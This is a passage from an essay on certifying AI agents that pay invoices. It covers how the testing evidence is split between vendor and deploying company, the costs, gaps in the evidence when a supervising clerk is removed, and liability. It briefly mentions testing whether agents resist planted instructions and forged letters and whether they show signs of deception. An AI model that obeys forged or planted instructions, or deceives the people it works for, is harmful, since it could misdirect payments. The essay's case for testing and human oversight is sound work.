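| AIUC-1 | Voluntary | A vendor's agent and its safeguards | Partly, but not for a particular customer's job |

None of these schemes requires anyone to establish that a particular agent is competent to act alone in a particular job.

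### Dividing the work of certification

No single certifier knows both the model and the work well, so it makes sense to divide the evidence among several. The developer and independent testers would examine what stays much the same for every customer, such as whether the model resists planted instructions, stays within access barriers or shows signs of deception. The deploying company would measure the model's accuracy on the company's own work, the reliability of its domain check, and the share of errors its clerks catch.

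Dividing the work also saves money. Suppose a thorough set of model tests costs £50,000 and a trial on one company's invoices costs £5,000. If 40 companies each ran both, they would spend £2.2 million. If they shared one set of model tests and ran their own trials, they would spend £250,000. The shared tests could also be better than any a single accounts department could arrange, because few companies employ people who know how to attack a language model.

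Critics can object that dividing responsibility this way leaves gaps. The vendor might truthfully report that its agent resists forged letters when a clerk approves every change of bank details. The company might also truthfully report that the agent handled 500 genuine changes without a mistake, and then remove the clerk because of the vendor's results on forgeries. Nobody would have tested the agent against forged letters without a clerk. Such gaps can arise even where the law makes one regulator responsible for the whole aircraft, as the fragmented information about MCAS shows.

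Each report should therefore list the conditions it depends on, such as the tools, logins, approval rules and software version. The company can compare the lists before it grants any autonomy. In this example, the vendor's report would include "a clerk approves every change", and the company would see that its plan breaks that condition. The company should then test the complete arrangement with planted forgeries and the staff who will supervise the agent.

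One named person also has to sign for the combined result. For an accounts department, this should be someone in the deploying company, because the company chooses the agent's permissions and can withdraw them the same day. Where mistakes mainly harm outsiders, as in hiring or credit decisions, an independent certifier should also have to agree. Small companies may need help with the testing, and their accounting software supplier could run trials across many customers with similar invoices, leaving each customer to do a shorter trial of its own.

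A company might fairly complain that its signature makes it responsible for faults hidden in a model it cannot inspect. Contracts can deal with much of this by making each side liable for its own statements. The vendor bears the loss if it overstated the agent's resistance to forged letters, and the company bears it if it let the agent pay invoices from outside the certified domain. If both statements were true and the combination still failed, the company should bear the loss because it signed for the combination. This gives it a good reason to test the whole arrangement first.
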